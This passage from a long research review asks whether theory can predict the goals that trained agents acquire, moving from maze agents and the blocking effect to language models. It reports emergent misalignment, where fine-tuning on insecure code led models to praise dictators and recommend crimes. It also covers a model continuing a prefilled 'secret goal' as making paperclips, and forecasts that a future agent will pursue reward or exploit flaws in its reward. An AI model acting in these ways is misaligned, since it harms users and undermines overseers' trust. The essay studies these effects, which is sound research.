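| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The most impressive test is the transfer from one-stage to two-stage agents. Brown and Young fitted the 57 numbers to one-stage agents, so the data could not show how a second goal interacts with a first. They used the projection rule to predict the two-stage agents, with about half the error of guessing.

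A model that fits separate feature values to each agent's own choices reaches 0.125, the best possible result for any model that adds up feature values, but it uses 2,980 fitted numbers instead of 57. Latent policy gradients cover about 89% of the distance from guessing to that limit without fitting values to each agent separately. In the data used for fitting, latent policy gradients also picked the more popular object in 87.7% of the pairs that weren't near-ties. Without the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure falls to 79.0%, which is the fairer measure of whether the model predicts relative preferences.

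There is strong evidence that earlier goals matter, but much weaker evidence that the model captures how their order matters. The version that uses only the last stage did much worse throughout. The version that ignores order did only about 1% worse on the full data, although it did 9% worse in the transfer from one stage to two. Brown and Young say that order effects are real but explain a fairly small part of the variation, and that their equations may not have captured them fully.

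This may be partly because order had few chances to matter. Of the 108 agents that trained without distractors, only 40 had two goals that shared exactly one feature. The other agents had a single stage, two unrelated goals or the same goal twice. A data set with more overlapping goals would test the prediction better.

### Weaknesses

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history. Since the random seed alone can change what an agent prefers, some of the remaining error may be due to chance, which no model based on training history could predict. They argue that having many similar histories serves a similar purpose to repeating seeds. This is reasonable for the averages, which one unusual agent barely affects. But measuring how much two agents with the same history differ would take a few hundred more runs.

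They also used only standard convolutional networks and one training algorithm, PPO. They attribute the strong influence of shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained convolutional agents, and theirs mostly followed colour. The networks, mazes and colours differed between the two studies, and nobody has worked out which difference was responsible. The saliency matrix would probably need refitting for each new set-up, even if the projection rule still held.

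The researchers also knew which features to put in the model, because they built every object out of one colour and one shape. Their red, green and blue each occupy a single colour grid, which avoids the ambiguity that split the yellow-line agents. Outside a maze like this, a designer wouldn't know whether the network divides the world into colours and shapes or in some other way.

The fitted matrix suggests that the network may respond partly to whether a shape is solid or hollow, a feature that isn't on the list. The matrix's largest positive link between two shapes is between the circle and the diamond, and the hollow diamond's strongest link is with the ring. The matrix can represent such resemblances as feature confusion, but a person has to notice the pattern and name the feature.

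An object's value to an agent is only roughly the sum of the values of its features. A model that gives each agent a separate value for every object reaches a loss of 0.092, against 0.125 for one that uses a value for every feature. So some agents value particular combinations, such as a red cross, more or less than the sum of their parts. Brown and Young tried adding pairwise combinations but removed feature confusion to limit the number of parameters. The resulting loss of 0.161 was worse than the main model's but better than the 0.177 of a model with neither, so combinations do seem to carry some information.

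### A rule from animal learning

The model has a precedent in psychology, which Brown and Young acknowledge. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats to expect an outcome after one cue and then presented that cue together with a new one. The rats learned almost nothing about the new cue, an effect psychologists call blocking. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how blocking undermined the idea that animals learn to associate any two things that occur close together. Animals learn about a cue from an outcome only if the outcome is partly unexpected.

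*Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that finds a fruit tree in a season when the tree has no smell. It learns to look for the tree's shape. When the smell returns, the squirrel keeps using the shape, and if it later meets the smell without the shape, it ignores the smell.

The Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972 put this into a formula, which *How common is a common error term?* writes as

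ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV).

Here ΔV is how much the animal learns about a cue on one trial, α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome, λ is the most total strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The difference in the bracket is the animal's prediction error. In the maze, the target value 1/τ corresponds to λ and the goal's current value corresponds to ΣV. Red had already supplied half of the red ring's value, so the ring shape could gain only half as much. If the agent had learned to value red alone at 4, the ring shape would have gained nothing, as in full blocking.

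Psychologists don't agree on how reliable blocking is. One group failed to reproduce it in 15 experiments, according to *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, and a critic replied that similar cues should block each other weakly or not at all. Something like blocking does occur in the maze agents, though.

Dudhabhate and Costa list several gaps in the Rescorla–Wagner model, including that it does not represent time and treats each trial as a single event. Latent policy gradients also treat an episode as a single event. The equations contain no walls, distances or routes, and assume that the agent can get to whatever it prefers. They therefore describe what the agent pursues but almost nothing about how it learned to get there, which is the opposite of a regret curve.

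### The same rule in learning theory

The Rescorla–Wagner model comes from psychology, but Hoppe, Hendriks and colleagues (2022) explain in *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* that it is a version of the delta rule, an early method for training neural networks with one layer of weights. Backpropagation, which computes the parameter adjustments in modern networks, generalizes the same rule.

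There is also a closer match in recent theory. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed a linear model that learns several tasks in turn and has more parameters than it needs. If it trains on each task until the error is zero, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to where it started. Each task is therefore a projection, and for a task with one example x and a correct answer y, the update is

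w + [(y − x·w) / ‖x‖²] x.

This is Brown and Young's formula with Sᵀφ in place of x and 1/τ in place of y. So their model treats each stage of training as if the agent were using linear regression to learn a single fact, that this goal is worth 1/τ.

Evron and colleagues found that, after a single pass through two tasks, forgetting is greatest when the angle between the tasks is intermediate, rather than when the tasks are nearly identical or unrelated. Because of the match, the maze model has a similar property. Suppose the first stage supplies a share c of the second goal's target value. The second stage adds the remaining 1 − c, which also raises the first goal's value by c times that amount. The first goal then leads by c(1 − c) times the target, which is largest when c is one half. In the example, c is one half because the red cross and the red ring share one of their two features.

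Evron and colleagues also show that, if one solution fits all the tasks, no stage of training moves the linear model further from it. Alternating between the red cross and the red ring should therefore shrink the first goal's advantage. The cross's lead falls from 1 to 0.5 after a third stage, on the cross again, and to 0.25 after a fourth, on the ring. The predicted preference for the cross falls from 73% to 62% and then 56%. Brown and Young stopped at two stages, so nobody knows whether real agents would do this.

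Although the formulas are similar, Brown and Young's has not been derived from deep learning theory. Evron and colleagues note that results about linear regression apply to deep networks in the neural kernel regime, the wide-network limit in which internal representations barely change. In that regime, theorists can compute from the architecture how much training on one input changes the output for another. Brown and Young's similarity table, which they get by multiplying the saliency matrix by its own transpose, describes the same kind of effect for coloured shapes, but they fitted it to the behaviour of trained agents. Their network has an ordinary width and learned from rewards, so the computed similarities might not match the fitted ones.

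For now, latent policy gradients are best understood as a psychological model of an artificial learner. The model's equations happen to be a case that learning theory has already solved. Someone could test whether the connection goes deeper by computing the similarities from the untrained network and checking whether they predict which features the agents come to value. If they did, the theory would explain why crosses count for more than black, instead of only measuring the difference.

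### What the model ranks, and what it leaves to people

The model is best at ranking. Given a training history and a list of 24 objects, it orders the objects by how much the agent will value them and predicts how strong each preference will be, even for histories it wasn't fitted to. Unlike the local learning coefficient, which could not distinguish a goal from its mirror image, the model has the features of the training goal among its inputs, so swapping red for blue in training changes its predictions.

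The ranking still depends on tests of other agents. Brown and Young had to train many agents, put them in unfamiliar mazes and record their choices before the model could predict anything about a new training history. The method would be useful to a designer who wanted to compare thousands of possible training sequences after testing a few hundred, but less useful to someone who planned to train a single very expensive system.

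The equations for distractors suggest one use for the rankings. Suppose an agent trains to reach a red cross in a maze that also contains a red ring as a distractor. In the three-feature example, with every value starting at 0, the first simulated step raises the value of crosses twice as much as the value of red and lowers the value of rings. A designer who wanted the agent to care about shape could therefore choose a distractor of the same colour as the target, and use the model to compare candidates before training an agent with any of them.

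The model doesn't identify an agent's goals. People chose "red" and "cross" as its inputs, so if an agent had learned to seek large objects, the model's predictions would show only an unexplained preference for some shapes. The model also represents goals only in a limited sense. The Elo scores summarize what a trained agent does when it faces objects from the list, and obtaining them required 27,600 test episodes per agent but no theory of training.

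## Can any theory predict what a large language model will pursue?

Brown and Young could predict their maze agents' preferences because they had built every object out of ten known features. Nobody has such a list for a large language model. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention a case at OpenAI in which training rewarded a chatbot for metaphors about creatures when it was instructed to act nerdy. The habit spread to conversations without that instruction, and the chatbot brought up goblins where they were out of place. Someone listing in advance the goals a chatbot might acquire would probably have missed this one.

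Language models also have a different starting point. The mouse's network began with random parameters, so whatever it pursued had to come from the grids, the reward and its inductive bias. A language model first goes through pretraining, learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, web pages and code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that good prediction requires modelling the people in the text. In a story that one pretrained model completed, Linda wants a reference from David, who secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm one. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to represent what David wants.

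So a pretrained model can already represent a great many goals. Developers then post-train it, usually in several stages, on sample dialogues, comparisons between answers, and tasks with a reward. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that researchers do not fully understand how reinforcement learning interacts with a pretrained model.

Goals can therefore come from fiction as well as from reward. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reply for it with a sentence about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The example is weak evidence that the model pursues paperclips, since the opening already implied a secret goal, but it suggests that the idea of paperclips came from such stories.

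### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took a language model with ordinary safety training and trained it further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment (Nadaf 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

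Their control used the same vulnerable code, but the requests presented it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. The model had nearly the same text to imitate in both data sets, so the code can't be the whole explanation.

The 6,000 examples are ambiguous in the same way as the mouse's training grids. "Write insecure code" and "be a malicious character" both fit them, and differ only on questions that the examples don't cover. In the maze, people could look at the grid and suggest that the mouse might be learning to reach the corner rather than the cheese. But experts surveyed before the insecure-code result came out found it highly unexpected, as Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*.

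In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. Researchers call this weird generalization. Nothing in the training was harmful, so the phenomenon is not limited to misalignment.

The measurements depend on human categories. In the protocol that Betley and colleagues introduced, people chose the questions and decided what "aligned" means. A second language model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The resulting rate describes how a model tends to answer questions. It would take different tests to find out whether a model that writes about wanting power would take steps to get it.

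The effect also varies a lot. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same two data sets, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned after insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version, whereas insecure code had originally produced more misalignment. Nadaf also cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein that largely failed to reproduce emergent misalignment across openly available models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on real chemistry answers from Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from further training itself, whatever its content.

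### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues explain these results with their persona selection model. Pretraining gives the network a repertoire of characters, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give the example's output in response to its input. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

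The reasoning resembles a Bayesian update. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives 99% weight to the Assistant being careful and 1% to its being malicious. A careful assistant writes insecure code unasked in 1% of replies, and a malicious one in 50%. After one example of insecure code, the weight on "malicious" rises to 34%, and after two it is 96%. But if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the examples are not evidence for either and the weight stays at 1%. This matches the educational control. It also matches inoculation prompting, in which developers keep unwanted behaviour from spreading by rewording training requests to make it look acceptable.

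The same reasoning applies to the archaic bird names, since people who use them are more likely to live in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues also describe a model trained on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any demonstrations. When researchers told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Most of this is explanation after the fact, because Marks and colleagues apply the model to surprising results that others had already published. But the rule can also be applied before training, and it is the closest thing so far to a method for predicting what a language model will pursue. Its weak point is that somebody has to decide what sort of character would behave as the training data shows. Insecure code might come from a malicious, careless or sarcastic person, and the model would generalize differently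 in each case. The rule gives no weights for these possibilities, so a person has to supply them from general knowledge of people.

Nadaf tested whether such a character exists in the network before the narrow training. The experiment compares two explanations of emergent misalignment. One is that the model treats bad data as evidence about who is speaking and revises its representation of the speaker, which it uses everywhere. The other is that the changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

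To find a representation of the speaker, Nadaf had the model write a response and then process it twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the response was the same both times, the difference in the network's activity reflects how the model represents the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas and extracted a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional activity space for each. The overlap between areas averaged 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

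Nadaf then trained the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activity at every step. Without this removal, the training made 27.7% of answers misaligned, but with it, no answers were misaligned. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without training on bad advice, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers while the text remained coherent.

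This favours the first account, because the structure that carries the broad change was already there and an experimenter could find it without studying a misaligned model. However, removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to produce. The removal may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, which would prevent misalignment in a less interesting way. The results also come from only one model, and Nadaf chose to contrast reckless and cautious speakers after others had reported what emergent misalignment looks like. Someone who had never heard of it would have had to guess which contrast to try, and might have tried formal and casual speakers.

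The second account also remains possible. Nadaf calculated how the first training step would shift the model's preference between a misaligned and an aligned answer. Insecure code pushed it towards the misaligned answer more than the educational version did in 69% of the question groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. Ordinary chat data pushed harder than insecure code. The calculation predicted how much the model's preference would move on each question later in training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80, but Nadaf cautions that it mostly identifies questions on which any training moves the model easily.

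### Is the broad solution easier to learn?

A network trained on bad financial advice could learn to give bad advice only about money, or in general. Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that the general solution is much easier to reach, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. This resembles the free energy trade-off, where a simpler solution can beat a more exact one. Their comparison ranks two solutions they had already identified, because the general one was already known as emergent misalignment and the narrow one was what people had expected.

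Zhang and colleagues, who summarize that finding, looked for the narrow solution by varying the step size during training. They trained a model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules, some of which repeatedly raise and lower the step size and so might move the network into a different solution. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on general questions. The largest advantage shrank as they added test questions, so it was probably noise. Across models and data sets, misalignment mostly grew as the training loss fell. The narrow solution may still exist, but they did not find it by changing the schedule.

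Nadaf tested whether changing the speaker leaves the model's loss almost unchanged, which would let training drift in that direction. In singular learning theory, such a direction is called degenerate. Nadaf measured the exponent with which the loss rises as the parameters move along each direction. It is 2 for an ordinary bowl shape and higher for a flatter valley. The directions associated with the reckless character had an exponent of 2.001, against 2.002 for random directions. The method correctly returned 4.00 on an artificial example with a flat direction, so it could have detected one. The character directions were about seven times as steeply curved as random ones.

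That counts against the simplest geometric explanation, but doesn't settle whether the free energy formula would favour the broad solution. The formula depends on the learning coefficient of each finished solution, but Nadaf examined a small set of directions around the starting model.

Very little work derives the preferences of large language models from learning theory. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) is one of the few papers to attempt equations. In its framework, a model's alignment changes according to how the new training data compare with the aligned and misaligned replies the model would itself produce. The framework implies that a model that has had alignment training should recover much faster when trained on such data again, even if other training has since weakened its safe behaviour. Maze agents similarly kept traces of their first goal. The equations predict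 the degree of alignment over time, but they take the division into aligned and misaligned replies as given and would work the same way for any other division.

### How far a trait will spread

Theory may be able to predict how widely a known trait will spread, even if it can't yet predict which trait a model will acquire. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five language models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They varied the amount of data, the length of training, the step size and other settings. They then used a model judge to count how often each network showed the trait in the subject it had trained on and in other subjects.

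The two rates lie close to a straight line after a standard transformation, the probit, which replaces each percentage with the corresponding point on a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% about 2. For instance, suppose the line for medicine and home repairs is

(score in home repairs) = −0.5 + 0.6 × (score in medicine).

A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would then give unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time, and one that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 54% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but the real fits were tight, with an R² of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of subjects when Mukherjee and colleagues pooled the five models.

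Predictions were less accurate for models left out of the fit. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe advice, and OLMo transferred unsafe advice from sports to medicine far less than the other models did. The line also requires the trained model's rate in the subject it was trained on, so it can replace tests in other subjects but can't predict anything before the model is trained.

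Changing the usual settings moved a network along the line without changing its slope, so a developer could reduce the spread mainly by teaching the trait less strongly. Restricting training to the last three layers did lower the slope for unsafe advice, in all ten pairs of subjects. It made no difference for sycophancy, which appeared about as often in new subjects as in the original one. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why the layers matter. Adding an "unsafe" pattern to the network's activity at different depths did not reproduce the effect.

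Zhao and colleagues studied how trained behaviours spread across instructions rather than subjects. They trained two models on each of four behaviours, including mentioning goblins, under each of 15 system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), which produced 120 trained models. They defined the narrowness of a behaviour as its rate under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts that don't ask for it. A model that mentions goblins 90% of the time under its training prompt and 30% of the time under the others has a narrowness of 60 points.

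Their predictor uses only the model as it was before this training. They recorded its average internal activity under each prompt and measured how far this was from its activity under the default prompt, which they take to represent the default character. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts stayed narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. They suggest that training close to the default changes a character that the model uses everywhere. Consistent with this, first teaching the goblin habit under the default prompt reduced its narrowness under later prompts from 63.5 to 4.8 points.

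This is an advance prediction, and it could have warned a developer that a habit learned under a particular prompt would also appear under other prompts, but not that the habit would involve goblins. Researchers chose that behaviour for the experiment because it had already happened.

Zhang and colleagues found that a model's activity on a test question before narrow training accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly it answered that question after training. Fitting a formula to predict this still requires a judge to score answers from a model that has already gone wrong.

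### Which values change together

The closest equivalent of Brown and Young's rankings comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values, such as honesty, from the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. For each of 49 of these values, they trained separate copies of four models, using two training methods, and measured the effect on the other values.

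The test presents situations in which two values recommend different actions. If a model chooses the action a value recommends in 40% of that value's situations before training and 70% afterwards, training has closed half the gap to 100%, so the score is 0.5. A score of −1 means that the model never chooses that value's action after training. The results form a table with 49 rows and 66 columns that shows how training on each value affects the others.

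Liu and colleagues then tried to predict the table from the untrained models. In one method, they had the model write replies supporting and opposing each value, and took the difference between its average activity on the two sets. This gives each value a direction, and values with similar directions should move together. The best method based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the real table. Comparing the written descriptions of the values gave 0.05, or almost no correlation.

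The failure of the descriptions means that a developer can't work out the side effects of a value by reading its definition, but can partly estimate them from how the model behaves when it applies the value. Liu and colleagues cite work in which training a model to be more empathetic made it more likely to promote conspiracy theories, which the dictionary definition of empathy would not have suggested.

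A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable for a symmetric method, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect kindness differently than training on kindness affects honesty. Even a perfect symmetric method would reach only about 0.89. This model predicts less accurately than the maze model, but it can make forecasts without first training hundreds of agents to completion. The directions for the 66 values were also similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so a forecast for one model may partly carry over to another.

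Like the maze model, it ranks items on a list that people wrote. Each value is a phrase in a company document, and a language model measures it by judging choices in short written scenarios. If a model acquired a preference that isn't on the list, such as a liking for goblins, the table would not show it.

### Arguing from what training rewards

A different approach starts from the reward and reasons about which goals would earn it. *What goals will AIs have?*, a forum post from 2025, does this for an imagined future system called Agent-3. Developers train it on a huge variety of tasks, mostly in AI research, and reward it mainly for results. A small part of its training concerns a written specification of good conduct. Three of the post's contributors estimated the probability that each kind of goal would feature prominently in the system's behaviour. Several kinds can feature at once, so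 the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of goal | Daniel | Thomas | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the written specification says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers meant | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting reward, or scoring well | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, and generally useful things such as resources | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as a role from science fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |

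The main argument for reward as a goal is that an agent pursuing anything else will sometimes score lower than it could. Training would correct it each time, until it cared only about the score. The mouse's training doesn't support a claim this strong, since the mouse never observes its reward. The argument depends on Agent-3 knowing that it is in training and understanding how the scoring works.

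Several replies weaken this argument. Training is finite, and situations where pursuing reward leads to different behavior than pursuing another goal might be rare. Another goal might also match the reward perfectly in every training task and be easier to learn. For example, a system trained early on thousands of computer games might come to like making score counters go up, and would be distracted if somebody added one to its office software.

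The disagreement is therefore about how often training separates the candidate goals, and which one the network learns most easily when training doesn't separate them. The first question is about the data, and developers could investigate it. On the second, the post uses the mouse as its example and calls prediction "more an art than a science (if even that)". Daniel gives reward ten times as much credence as Thomas does, and all three give at least 80% to a system that pursues different goals in different circumstances. That would make prediction harder still, because it would also have to cover when the system switches goals.

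Findings about training could narrow this range. One commenter on the post cites experiments on how far models exploit an imperfect reward, and tentatively suggests that if over 90% of the computing power goes into training on results, the system will exploit most errors in the reward. That would raise the credence for reward and its proxies and lower it for the written specification, but we still would not know which proxy the model would pursue.

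The amount of reinforcement learning also affects how far the character-based account applies. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's agency or whether the network could have aims of its own. In a discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter points to a scenario in which reinforcement learning uses more computing power than pretraining. As training moves in that direction, forecasters may be less able to rely on the kinds of people found in books and web forums, and their forecasts will depend more on what the tasks reward.

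## Can a goal be read from the behaviour or the weights of a finished network?

Once training is over, developers no longer depend on forecasts, because they can run the network in any situation they can build and look up every parameter. They still have to infer its goals from its behaviour or its computations.

### One policy, opposite rewards

Inferring a goal from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a policy, or with recordings of an agent's behaviour, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Classical methods assume that the agent acts optimally. That assumption can't single out a reward, because a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal and so explains any behaviour. Later methods allow for mistakes, and assume that an agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward.

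All these methods assume something about how the agent turns its reward into actions. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined what happens if the observer has to infer that as well. Here are two explanations of a mouse that always runs to the cheese:

- Cheese is worth +1 to the mouse, and the mouse always picks the move that leads to the most reward.
- Cheese is worth −1 to the mouse, and the mouse always picks the move that leads to the least reward.

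The explanation that the mouse wants cheese and picks the best move predicts the same behaviour as the perverse explanation that it wants to avoid cheese and picks the worst move. This holds in every grid, including grids nobody has built yet, so watching the mouse for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't be relied on to pick out the sensible explanation either. The perverse one is only two minus signs longer, one on the goal and one on the choice of move. A mouse that wants nothing and follows the fixed rule "run to the cheese" also fits the behaviour, and its description may be just as short.

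For a trained network, we can dismiss the perverse mouse because we know that training strengthened whatever earned reward. A milder version of the problem remains. Suppose the mouse chooses the cheese over the corner 73% of the time. A common model gives the probability of choosing the cheese as

e^(βd) / (e^(βd) + 1),

where d is how much more the mouse values the cheese and β is how reliably it acts on its preferences. A rate of 73% tells us only that βd is 1. The mouse could have a weak preference and act on it carefully (d = 1, β = 1), or have a strong preference and act on it clumsily (d = 10, β = 0.1). If further training raised β to 1 and left the preferences alone, the careful mouse would still choose the cheese 73% of the time, but the clumsy one would choose it more than 99.99% of the time.

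One remedy is to measure ability separately. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, describes a method for this by Tom Everitt and colleagues. It uses controlled tests to estimate an agent's abilities, calculates how well an agent with those abilities could do on the real task, and compares this with the agent's actual performance. For the mouse, the controlled test could be a maze with cheese and nothing else of interest. This works if the mouse does its best in the test. If it has little interest in cheese, it will look less able than it is.

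### Rewards that no behaviour can separate

Even an observer who knows how the agent chooses can't always recover its reward. Joar Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave behaviour the same, under several standard assumptions about how agents choose. Only some of these changes matter for prediction.

Suppose one mouse gets a reward only for reaching the cheese. Another gets the same reward, plus 1 for every step that brings it closer and minus 1 for every step that takes it further away. If the cheese is six steps away, the direct route earns the second mouse 6 extra. A detour with eight steps closer and two away also earns 6 extra. Every route to the cheese earns the same bonus, so the bonus gives the mouse no reason to prefer one route over another.

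The general version, called potential shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a route, each added term cancels part of the next, and what remains depends only on where the route started, provided Φ is 0 where it ends. This cancellation does not depend on the maze's walls, so a mouse that loves cheese and a mouse that also loves getting closer to cheese would take the same routes in any maze, and it would not matter if a developer confused them.

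Suppose the mouse can pull a lever that opens one of two doors with equal probability. The lever is worth 1 on average if there is a reward of 1 behind each door, or if there is a reward of 2 behind the left door and 0 behind the right. A mouse that maximizes its average reward pulls the lever equally often in both cases. If someone rewires the lever to always open the right door, a mouse with the first reward keeps pulling it and a mouse with the second stops. An observer can't predict which will happen from any amount of data on the original lever. The same problem arises when the cheese always lies in the corner.

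### Choosing the test environments

The observer could rewire the lever on purpose. In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh found that an observer who designs the environments in which the agent acts can remove most of the ambiguity about the agent's goal.

Suppose we know that a mouse discounts its rewards with γ = 0.95, and we want to know how much it values the cheese relative to the corner. We build mazes with the corner one step away and the cheese n steps away, where reaching either ends the episode, and gradually increase n. The mouse goes for the cheese as long as the cheese's value times 0.95^(n−1) is greater than the corner's value. If it goes for the cheese when n is 14 but switches to the corner when n is 15, it values the cheese between 1.95 and 2.05 times as much as the corner.

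According to Arghal and colleagues, results of this kind assume that the observer can build fully observable environments and test the agent in them, and that the agent always maximizes its reward and generalizes perfectly to each new environment. They consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for agents based on language models. Perfect generalization is doubtful for the mouse too, because any maze we design to separate two goals is likely to differ from the training mazes. An odd choice there could mean that the network has an unexpected goal or that it has stopped working properly. When agents in the yellow-line experiment chose the gem, it was partly because the image had shrunk until the line disappeared.

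Experiments can still reveal a lot about an agent's goals in a small world, as Brown and Young showed by offering their maze agents pairs of objects. Tests can also turn up behaviour that nobody trained for, as Arghal and colleagues found with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with open weights. They asked it to reach a goal square in small text mazes in as few steps as possible. Some mazes contained a key that opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. Other mazes had a key but no door, and the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. In these mazes, 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The effect was small, and it would be a stretch to call collecting keys a goal of the model, but behaviour alone doesn't show how strong such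 a tendency must be to count as a goal.

### Is a goal in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that we can draw a line between systems that have goals and systems that don't. They start with a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which says a system is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimizing that function. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, all moves are equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. MacDermott's measure gives this case a score of zero, as it does whenever the system can't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard then add a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They argue that whether the mouse "affects" the outcome here depends on how the modeller chooses to describe the situation.

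These cases are odd, but the objection about detail also applies to ordinary ones. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. Each extra condition makes a slightly different goal, which an observer can distinguish from the original only when the condition fails. Since one can always add another condition, no finite set of tests identifies a goal completely.

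Measuring goal-directedness is harder with a second mouse. If both are after the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and vice versa. The usual diagrams are built for a single agent and don't allow such loops. The methods that do allow them need an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

The objection about detail is correct, but it only rules out a complete description of a goal, which developers don't usually need. Whether the mouse prefers cheddar to mozzarella makes no practical difference if it will only meet cheddar. But developers have to guess which distinctions will matter later, such as the one between real cheese and the plastic cheese that the level generator left out.

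### A thousand networks and two tasks

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against looking for goals inside a network, because the same goal could take very different forms in different networks, or even within one. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the network. Their example is a mouse that finds cheese by searching for something yellow, and so never represents cheese itself.

To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and gave the trained weights to a second program that had to identify which task each network had learned. Neither a linear nor a non-linear version of this program did better than chance. They acknowledge that the program's own inductive bias could be responsible, but conclude that "goals are not directly encoded" and that most pairs of goals are indistinguishable.

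The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The weights determine everything a network does, so if two networks sort points differently, the information that distinguishes them must be in the weights. One could find out which task a network had learned by testing whether it sorts points from each task correctly. If it sorts both sets equally well, then training on either task can produce the same function, and there is no difference to find.

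A network's goal is hard to read from its raw weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and that one task requires the product ab to be positive while another requires it to be negative. The networks (1, 1) and (−1, −1) solve the first task, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) solve the second. On a graph of a against b, no straight line separates the first pair from the second, but the sign of ab does.

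Larger networks make this much harder. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of ten hidden units has 3,628,800 possible orderings. A program that learns from a thousand examples has to learn that these orderings are all equivalent while also learning to recognize the tasks. In a linear network with a hidden layer, we can also mix the units in infinitely many other ways and undo the mixing in the next layer.

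This objection matters most to anyone who wants a goal detector that works across many networks. Someone studying a single network can work with its particular arrangement of units, and can also look at activations (the numbers the units output on a given input) instead of weights. Rajcic and Søgaard criticize earlier work that trained classifiers on activations, but their own experiment didn't test such classifiers.

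Researchers can train a probe to find the position of the cheese in a network's activations because that position varies from grid to grid, which gives them many labelled examples, but the goal of a finished network usually doesn't vary. If the mouse always seeks the corner, there are no cases in which the same network seeks something else, so researchers can't train a probe to identify its goal. They therefore look for something that does vary, such as a location or a planned route, and then test whether the network uses it.

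### Maps inside a language model

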